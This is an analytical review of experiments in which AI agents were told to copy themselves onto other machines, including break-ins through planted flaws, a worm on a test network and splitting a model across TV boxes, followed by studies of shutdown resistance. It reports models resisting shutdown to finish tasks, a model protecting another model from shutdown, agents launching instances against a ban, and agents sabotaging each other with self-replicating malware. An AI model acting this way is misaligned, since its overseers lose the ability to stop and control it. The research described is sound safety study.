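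Rohlf thought an agent might cover its running costs through freelance work or "bug bounties", which companies pay to people who report security flaws. It probably couldn't earn enough that way to train new models. Crime might bring in more, but it would attract the police and security researchers. He doubted that models could yet plan and manage any such income. The 2026 experiments don't settle this, because the researchers supplied the machines. They do suggest that some agents wouldn't need an income, because when an agent runs on a stolen machine, the owner pays for the chips and electricity, though the agent risks losing the machine when the owner finds out.

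Rohlf's claim about hacking has held up least well. He wrote that no existing model could find and exploit flaws as it went along, which a replicating system would need to do. In Air and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, from August 2025, never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The targets were deliberately easy. Breaking in was usually easier than installing the model afterwards, and many runs failed at that later step.

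Rohlf also argued that attackers can't see enough of a distant server to find subtle flaws in it. The Toronto agent started with no information about the network and still found ways in, but it was looking for known kinds of weakness, which require much less inside knowledge than the flaws he meant. Most real attacks also use known weaknesses, so attackers' limited view of a server protects fewer machines than his argument suggests.

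For agents that companies run themselves, Rohlf trusted sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The evidence since then is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox, though it didn't copy its weights. The Toronto researchers kept their worm contained even after it had gained full control of the machines inside the test network. They had placed the controls outside those machines, where the agent couldn't change them.

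Rohlf's last argument was that large worm outbreaks were common until the 2010s and then became rarer. Spies and criminals found better uses for valuable software flaws than worms that attract attention, software became harder to exploit, patches arrived sooner, and computers on the internet became less alike. Defenders also got better at detecting and organising against outbreaks. Rohlf accepted that worms were still possible, and gave WannaCry and NotPetya as recent examples.

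AI weakens some of these reasons. Differences between computers matter less to an agent that can adapt, and faster patching helps less if agents can use a flaw soon after it is published. Attackers who want to stay hidden still have good reason to avoid worms, especially worms that have to run a language model on their victims' machines. The two experiments did not test the point about organised defence, because neither included antivirus software or anyone trying to stop the copies.

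## Experiments in which AI models were told to copy themselves

To copy itself onto a new machine, an AI agent has to gain control of the machine, put the necessary files on it and get the model running. The new copy must do the same elsewhere for the copying to continue. Between December 2024 and October 2026, several groups of researchers told agents to do some or all of this. Each group also did part of the work for the agents, usually by preparing the machines, and the results depend heavily on which part the researchers did. Because the agents were told to make copies, the success rates measure their ability to do so rather than how likely they are to try without being asked.

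### Copying with full access to the machine

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models that anyone could download could already copy themselves. They built agents on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave them software that let them run commands, and told them to replicate. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the system was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. The paper's title said that AI had crossed a "red line" because some scientists and companies had named self-replication as an ability that should make developers stop and add safeguards.

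In March 2025 the same group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had succeeded in copying themselves. Some of the 11 used models with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a good personal computer. Air and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model, succeeded in 70% of its trials.

Sceptics objected that copying files is trivial, since a short script can do it without AI. The Fudan agents also had full access to the machine that would run the copy, so they didn't have to get past a password or pay for hardware.

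Self-replication was difficult enough that 21 of the 32 AI systems failed at it. The agents had no prepared script, so they had to plan the installation themselves, and Pan and colleagues reported that some of them coped with missing software or weak hardware. The experiments showed that some agents could install themselves on a computer they already controlled, but didn't test whether an agent could take control of one.

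### Testing the skills separately

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers much more of the replication process, but it tests the steps separately, using 20 families of tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine families.

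Success in one of ten attempts is a generous standard. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)^10

This passes 50% when p is about 6.7%, so a model could meet the standard on a task that it fails fourteen times out of fifteen. The standard is reasonable for testing whether a model has an ability at all, and an agent in the outside world could often try again too. But some failures are hard to undo. If a cloud company closes an agent's account for suspected fraud, the agent can't simply repeat the step.

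Completing a whole replication is also harder than completing any one step. If each of four steps succeeds half the time, all four succeed only about 6% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models could rent cloud servers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some companies require and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly. According to Air and colleagues, the institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

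Air and colleagues mainly criticise RepliBench because it never asks an agent to go through the whole sequence. A model might pass every test and still lose track of what it was doing halfway through a real attempt. It might also fail a test but get round the problem in practice, for example by running on a stolen machine instead of earning money to rent one.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a machine, install a working model there, and have the new copy do the same to another machine.

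In most runs, a GPU server held two isolated environments that behaved like separate computers. One contained the agent and a set of model files. The other, the target, ran a small web application with a security flaw the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a login, take control of the target and get the model running. The researchers carried out more than 1,000 runs, using four kinds of flaw and 22 wordings of the instructions.

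The researchers made breaking in easy. They told the agent which machine to attack, each flaw was a simple example of a common type, and the target had nothing to detect or block an intruder. The application also stored a login for the machine itself, which real web applications rarely do. The target also always had a GPU and enough disk space for the model.

The table gives the results against the first target. The percentages in the fourth column leave out runs in which the model refused, as Air and colleagues' figures do. In the last column, refusals count as failures.

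| Model | What it installed | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
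| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, the time between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

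The improvement came entirely from copying the model after the break-in, the step that sceptics of the Fudan studies called trivial. This meant moving about 119 gigabytes of weights to an unfamiliar machine and getting the model to answer. Opus 4, one of the best models of May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the files in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, moved the files in all 35 and got a working copy in 29.

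All six hosted models installed Qwen instead of themselves, so their results show only how well they can break in and install software. Only the four Qwen models could copy themselves, and three of them did. The most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, needs one GPU, which rents for one or two dollars an hour.

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. But it makes some models look much more likely to agree to copy themselves than they were. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. The refusals were inconsistent and depended partly on how the researchers described the task.

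Copies that made further copies were rarer. Air and colleagues took a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and set the new copy to attack another target. It succeeded in 9% of runs, and the next copy in line succeeded in 6%. Together with the 19% for the first step, that gives the chance of three copies in a row if every agent has one attempt:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001, or one in a thousand

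Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented server in Canada. The model copied itself three times in a row, first to the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India, finding a different planted flaw each time. The last copy could have continued, but the researchers ended the experiment. This was a single run, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

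Assuming one attempt per agent is also odd, because an agent that fails usually keeps running and can try again or choose another machine. Whether the copies multiply depends on how many working copies an average copy makes before someone stops it. If that number is above one, they can spread even though most attempts fail.

Air and colleagues accept that their targets were much easier than real ones. They reply that the study's main contribution is showing what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows models getting better at hacking. This seems fair, since so many runs failed after the agent had taken control. But because the targets were so easy, 81% is not the chance that an agent could infect a real company's server. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable over the internet and have flaws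 that an agent can exploit, but they didn't test this.

### A week on an undefended network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026, Jonas Guan and colleagues tested whether an AI-driven worm could spread through a network of very different machines without any prior information about them. They gave their agents a week to keep trying.

The network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on larger ones. Some ran current operating systems, and others ran versions more than ten years old. The researchers planted weaknesses that were either known software flaws or careless mistakes, such as a bad setting. In each of 15 trials, they released one agent and left it alone for seven days.

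In an average run, the agents correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and put running copies on 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues give the share controlled as 73.8%, which is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 machines. The longest line of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in some runs.

In this experiment, taking control of a machine led to a copy almost nine times out of ten, a much higher rate than the Qwen models had in Air and colleagues' tests. This was partly because the researchers' installation tools helped, and partly because many of the copies were only scaffolds, which are easier to install than a model.

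Repetition also helped the worm spread. Individual attacks often failed, and the Toronto researchers describe the agent's ability to carry them out as fragile. But the worm soon had many copies, which shared what they had learned and returned to difficult machines until one got in. A single-attempt success rate, like those in the table above, would have made this worm look much less effective than it was.

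The model was an ordinary open-weight one from 2025, and the researchers didn't retrain it. In earlier evaluations, models that fit on a single GPU had seemed too weak for such work, but the Toronto researchers think those results were misleading because the models lacked specialised knowledge. Their scaffold supplied that knowledge when the model needed it, and the model's reasoning was then good enough. If they are right, a poor score on a replication test may reflect a poor scaffold, and someone could make the same model more dangerous by improving the scaffold, without changing the model. Much of the worm's success would also be due to the security experts who spent a long time fixing its mistakes.

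The test conditions favoured the worm. The researchers gave every machine a weakness, left the network undefended, and assumed that the worm had already captured some GPU machines outside the network, which it used to run its model at the start of each trial. The experiment therefore shows that the worm could move its reasoning onto newly captured machines, but not that it could have captured the first ones.

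Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding or resisting removal, because those features would have been useful to criminals and weren't needed to answer the research question. In this respect, their worm faced harder conditions than an attacker's would.

For the same reason, they left parts of the method out of the paper, including much of how the agent organises its reasoning, the tools it uses and how they solved several development problems. They consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies before publishing. Withholding the details makes it harder for other researchers to check how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. The team planned to release the test network and to let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm.

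### Television boxes instead of data centres

Both of these projects needed data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a self-copying AI could manage without them. They work at Anthropic on the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. On 12 October they wrote that within months, small models might be able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. Their evidence comes from several separate experiments, but no small model copied itself from one real household device to another in any of them.

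In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, running inference on unfamiliar hardware. This is difficult to automate because every combination of chip and operating system causes different errors. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The machines included a Mac, a gaming GPU and a small board for robotics projects, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

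Some agents in these tests could leave notes on what had gone wrong. When one got stuck, the researchers' software started a new agent and gave it the notes. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time and later generations between 61% and 84%, although the model's weights never changed. These "generations" were successive attempts at installation, not copies spreading between machines, but a real worm could pass on notes in the same way. 量子位 adds that the researchers also let the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. This didn't help, apparently because the small model didn't understand its problems well enough to ask useful questions.

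The experiment that drew the most attention used 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers divided the model among them. Each box did its share of the calculation and passed the result to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer takes roughly 15 minutes, and a task that requires an agent to write 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half.

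Here, the researchers set everything up and the model didn't copy anything, so the result shows only that the hardware is sufficient. 量子位 reports that Zhou and Freeman compared their setup with Kimwolf, a botnet that at its height included more than two million devices, mostly boxes of this kind and cheap routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens per second, about what 40 H100 GPUs could produce, but 133,000 groups at 0.39 tokens per second would produce only 52,000. The true figure might be lower still, because the 15 boxes shared one local network, and boxes in different homes would have slower connections.

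*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes another experiment, run on a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 量子位 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. It was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. Smaller ones could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

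The researchers made this test easy too. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how well it would do against real devices. GLM-5.2 was also far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the worm from there, installing Llama-3.1-8B on each device. Zhou and Freeman warn that a worm built on small models would have no central point to switch off, but the worm in their test had one, the server running GLM-5.2.

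#### The forecast for the end of 2026

The warning about the coming months is extrapolated from how quickly small open-weight models had improved. Zhou and Freeman calculated that, if the trend continued, a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, as the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. They expect a worm of this kind to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. Even so, if the number doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, one infected device would become a million in about two months.

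In early December 2026 the forecast had a few weeks left, and none of the experiments described here had fulfilled it. Qwen3.6-27B, which is within the size limit, had copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests in May, but on data-centre GPUs and with a scaffold that gave the copying to a second agent. Nobody has reported how it would do on Zhou and Freeman's eight machines. Even if a small model completed their test by the end of the year, the devices would be simulated and require no login. A model of nearly 30 billion parameters would also have to run on real devices of that kind. So far, that means splitting it across a dozen or more of them and waiting a long time for each answer.

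#### Kurtzer's criticism

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's conclusion the day after it appeared. Nolan quotes him as saying that "the experiment was engineered to succeed", and that it still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the machines were open to anyone. He saw no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models become able to replicate themselves.

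Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2 didn't replicate itself in the strict sense, since its weights stayed on the server. Only the worm's software and a smaller model, controlled from elsewhere, spread. He is also right that there was no hacking. But Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged this in the post, and the missing login may be less artificial than it sounds. Botnets like Kimwolf have reached millions of devices because manufacturers sell devices with poor security and then don't update them. Tests on a random sample of real television boxes would show how much difference a login makes, but researchers couldn't ethically run them on other people's devices.

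His point about agency counts against calling the result "rogue AI", but not against the experiment itself, because testing whether a model can do something requires asking it to try. Zhou and Freeman themselves admit, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

The title of the post says only that AI models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre, but the experiments support a slightly weaker claim. A small model can install another model on many kinds of hardware, cheap devices can jointly run a fairly capable model very slowly, and a large model can manage copying across undefended machines. Nobody has combined these abilities in one system.

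A small test by Adrian Saxton, who writes about AI security, suggests one reason why that is difficult. Saxton put a Google model with a billion parameters on the cheap single-board computer that controls Saxton's home lights. The computer has 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the television boxes. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, faster than Saxton reads, and passed six of eight checks. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices and told it to refuse requests for any others, it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. The model wasn't connected to anything during the test. A version with 4 billion parameters would have needed more memory than the board could spare.

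This experiment took one evening and used six prompts, and Saxton draws no conclusion from it about worms. But a model that can't reliably keep to a list of three devices is unlikely to get through a long installation on an unfamiliar machine. Models that fit comfortably on one cheap device are not yet good enough, and more capable ones run slowly because they have to be spread over many devices. Better small models would ease both problems, so a lot depends on whether Zhou and Freeman's trend continues.

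### What each study showed

The servers in Air and colleagues' longest chain were on the public internet, but the researchers had rented and prepared all of them. The other experiments used the researchers' own machines or simulated networks.

| Study | What the agents did | What the researchers supplied or made easy | What the study did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, December 2024 and March 2025 | Started working copies of themselves; in the second study, 11 of 32 systems succeeded | Full access to the machine that would run the copy | That an agent could get control of another machine |
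| RepliBench, April 2025 | Completed many of the separate tasks that replication requires | A separate, limited task for each skill, with ten attempts | That any model could carry out the whole process |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Broke into a machine and installed a working model; one chain reached three new machines | A named target with a simple planted flaw, a suitable GPU and no defences | That agents could find and enter real servers, or that hosted models could copy their own weights |
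| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026 | Spread to 20.4 of 33 varied machines on average in a week | A weakness in every machine, GPU machines captured in advance, an elaborate scaffold and no defenders | That the worm could spread where most machines are secure and someone is trying to stop it |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Installed a small model on eight simulated devices in four of five trials; a separate test ran a larger model on 15 television boxes | Devices that required no login, and a server for the model in charge | That a small model could direct its own spread, or that any model could spread across real household devices |
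| All of these studies | Followed instructions to copy a model or to perform parts of the process | Machines set aside for the experiment | Any AI system spreading in the wild |

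## Whether AI systems copy themselves or resist shutdown without being told to

A computer worm copies itself because its programmer wrote code that does so, and it can't do anything else. An AI agent can do many things, and the agents in the replication experiments copied models because researchers had told them to. Without that instruction, an agent with the same ability might never try. The ability still matters, because a person who wanted copies to spread could give the instruction. But if agents tended to copy themselves unprompted, copies could spread without anyone intending it.

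### Why a goal might lead to copying

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, because a system can't pursue its goal once it stops running. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Staying on is "instrumental", meaning useful for something else, so the robot has this reason even if it doesn't fear death.

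Extended to copying, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI system has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to achieve it best.
2. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
3. So the system tries to prevent people from shutting it down.
4. Losing one copy matters less when others are running, so the system makes copies.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, makes the last step explicit and adds that such a system would have reason to keep its copies far apart. If people shut down each copy with probability q, and the shutdowns are independent, the chance of losing all n copies is qⁿ. With ten copies and a q of one half, that is about one in a thousand. Copies that all depend on one provider lack this protection, because a single decision can stop them all.

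The first step of the argument may not describe current models well. A language model learns to predict text and then to follow instructions, and neither requires a lasting goal. An agent's goal usually comes from its instructions, and the next user gives it a different one. But developers increasingly train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing, which probably makes them behave more like the systems in the argument.

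Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the move from the second step to the third because an agent can have several goals at once. Staying on helps the robot fetch coffee, but it may not help overall if the robot also aims to do what its owner asks. Thorstad makes a similar reply to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will try to keep anyone from pressing its shutdown button. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent is indifferent to whether it has interfered with the button. An agent that gave weight to people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent, and could prefer to keep working only until somebody asked it to stop.

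A request to stop also gives the agent information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot whose goal is to do what its owner wants, but which isn't sure what that is. Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the owner, which may be negative. If the robot goes ahead regardless, it can expect a value of E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it leaves the off switch alone, the owner will use it whenever U is below zero, and the expected value is

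E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U]

If the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, going ahead is worth 2 on average, but letting the owner decide is worth 5, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. It loses that reason if it is certain what the plan is worth, if the owner judges badly, or if its goal has nothing to do with the owner's wishes.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), as summarised by Thorstad, gave a reason to doubt that training would produce a system that accepts shutdown. They assumed that training leaves open how much a system values situations it has never met, and that every possible set of values is equally likely. For each version of the system that prefers shutdown in a new situation, another version with two of the values swapped prefers to stay on, provided it gives enough weight to the distant future. At most half of the versions then choose shutdown, and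 the share falls as the number of attractive alternatives grows. Thorstad replies that the possibilities aren't equally likely, because models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

The fourth step faces practical obstacles. Each copy in Air and colleagues' longest chain took about 54 minutes, so an agent with a ten-minute task would do better to finish it than to copy itself. A hosted model normally can't reach its own weights. Omohundro also points out in his post that a system can be surer of its own commitment to a goal than of anyone else's, so a copy is an imperfect substitute for continuing to run. The argument is strongest for a system that has a long-lasting goal, expects a shutdown and can run somewhere else.

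### Agents told to keep a service running

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being asked. They put each agent in charge of a service running on a group of machines and told the agent that it was part of that service. In the load test, requests piled up, and the agent had to bring the service back to a healthy state. In the termination test, instances of the service kept disappearing, and the agent's instructions described keeping the service available as its "primary mission". Neither test's instructions mentioned copying. Liu and colleagues reported the termination test again in February 2026.

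The researchers gave each of 21 models ten trials per test, counting three models twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. Three running instances were enough to complete either task. The table shows how often agents started more than they needed, and how often they completed the termination test by creating a separate service. Rows with two figures give one for each version of the same model.

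| Model | Too many instances, load test | Too many instances, termination test | Separate service, termination test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning | 0%, 0% | 50%, 70% | 40%, 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Mistral-small-3.1 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% | 20% |
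| Qwen3-32b, lower and higher figure | 80%, 100% | 40%, 70% | 0%, 10% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| QwQ-32b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8b, with and without reasoning | 50%, 70% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, Llama-3.1-70b, Llama-3.3-70b, Qwen-2.5-7b | 0% | 0% | 0% |

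Fourteen of the 21 systems started too many instances at least once in the load test, and 11 did so in the termination test. Liu and colleagues work at the same laboratory and report the same figures for the termination test, so their report isn't independent confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". That is strong wording for what happened. Starting more instances is the normal remedy for an overloaded service. In the termination test, the researchers describe a new service as an "escape", but creating one was also their criterion for completing the task, so an agent that did so had done what its instructions required.

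Many of the surplus instances look like mistakes. One agent using Qwen3-8b picked the wrong service from a list and increased it to ten instances, so it wasn't copying itself. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a suitable new service, saw that the old one was still shrinking, and created another. In one trial where Qwen3-8b wrote out its reasoning, it checked whether its new instance was working before adding any more.

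The measure is also questionable. In the termination test, Qwen-2.5-72b launched instances in eight of ten trials, and in a published log it repeatedly asks for nine, yet its rate of excess is zero. "Too many" apparently meant something different in this test than in the other, so comparing a model's two rates may be misleading.

Two variations on the load test come closer to isolating self-preservation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues told four models not to use any of the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which a model launched an instance fell from 90% to 20% for o4-mini and from 100% to zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but barely changed for Qwen3-32b, at 90%. The paper says that the Claude models stopped replicating, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 launching instances in every trial.

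In the second variation, the instructions kept the ban and added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. An agent trying to survive should have launched more instances than before. Three of the four models launched instances in the same share of trials as before, and two of those three started slightly fewer in total. Only o4-mini launched more, going from 2 instances across two of ten trials to 10 instances across three of ten. This result rests on three trials and could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that self-preservation can override a restriction. The stronger finding is that two of the models kept launching instances after being forbidden to use resources, with or without a threat, which an operator would want to prevent whatever the motive.

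### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, which later ran Air and colleagues' experiments, tested whether models would accept being shut down mid-task. According to Thorstad, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

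The researchers had told these models to solve the problems but had not told them to accept a shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes a similar instruction but reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the experiment. If so, small changes in the instructions can have very large effects.

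Critics argued that the models resisted shutdown because conflicting instructions confused them, not because they wished to survive. Google DeepMind researchers tested this on three leading models, which didn't include Grok 4. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared once the instructions also explained how to comply. The models still didn't resist when the researchers told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made them resist more if they had been trying to survive.

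Palisade's own explanation is similar. Its researchers, quoted by Live Science, say that some models probably learn in training "to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions". Both sides can therefore accept that the models were trying to finish the maths problems, and they disagree mainly about how worrying that is.

A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its problems is behaving, on a small scale, as the instrumental argument predicts. Like Russell's coffee robot, it can resist being switched off without any wish to survive, because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. If a clear instruction reliably prevents this, operators have an easy remedy, though they have to think of it in advance. It might not work if the model acquired its goal in training, since changing the prompt wouldn't remove the goal. Palisade's experiment didn't test that case, because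 the model's goal came from the prompt.

Conflicting instructions less obviously explain why models protected other models in a 2026 study from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes prevented the shutdown of a model it had dealt with on friendly terms. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of completing any task. In tests at Google DeepMind, by contrast, sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when the prompts left out that kind of emphasis.

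The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers suggested another cause, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). Models learn from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers, and the models may reproduce this pattern. A model could then resist shutdown without reasoning that doing so would serve a goal. This could happen even if the objections to the instrumental argument are correct. It would be hard to predict, because it would depend on how the situation resembled stories in the training data.

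### What newer models did

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models during ordinary programming work. It used 150 tasks and recordings of developer sessions, and interrupted each at ten points with six different requests to stop. It then noted what each model did next, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their operator.

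Most of the tested models nearly always stopped. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three collections of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

The models were less obedient when they couldn't verify the request. Biyani and colleagues also tested whether the models would obey false requests, by placing some in files that the models read as part of their work. A model should ignore these, since otherwise anyone who can edit a file could halt it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

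| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

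Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests that it couldn't verify, but it also ignored almost every false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to obey both kinds. A low rate of disobedience may therefore just mean that a model obeys anybody, and some apparent resistance is reasonable caution.

Some models confirmed that a request to stop was genuine and carried on anyway, so caution doesn't explain every failure to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was that the request seemed suspicious (39% of cases), followed by the importance of the task (22%). Others said they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated an order to stop as a deadline. When a message told it that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

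The reasons the models gave don't suggest a wish to go on existing, though models' stated reasons aren't always their real ones. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tested a very small model, similarly warns that when the model had to choose between KEEP and STOP, choosing KEEP did not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

The low rates don't prove that models have become safer since Palisade's experiment, because the tests differ. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown, whereas those in *ShutdownMod* could only stop, object or continue. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request would get a perfect score. Like Palisade, they tested only goals given in the prompt.

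Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download and run on a single data-centre GPU, had the worst result with the signature check. An operator can still end the program whatever the model replies. The reply would matter more if the model could also start copies elsewhere, but *ShutdownMod* gave the models no opportunity to do that.

### Claude agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents produced self-copying software that nobody had asked for. Three agents using the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers left them to work for four hours, and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

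Only one version of the program could be in use, so each agent kept finding its work undone. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other, and the sabotage escalated to self-replicating malware.

The agents wrote malware that copied itself, but Claude's own weights stayed on the servers that host the model. The malware was conventional software that could run without a GPU or a language model, so the experiment provides no evidence that Claude tends to copy itself.

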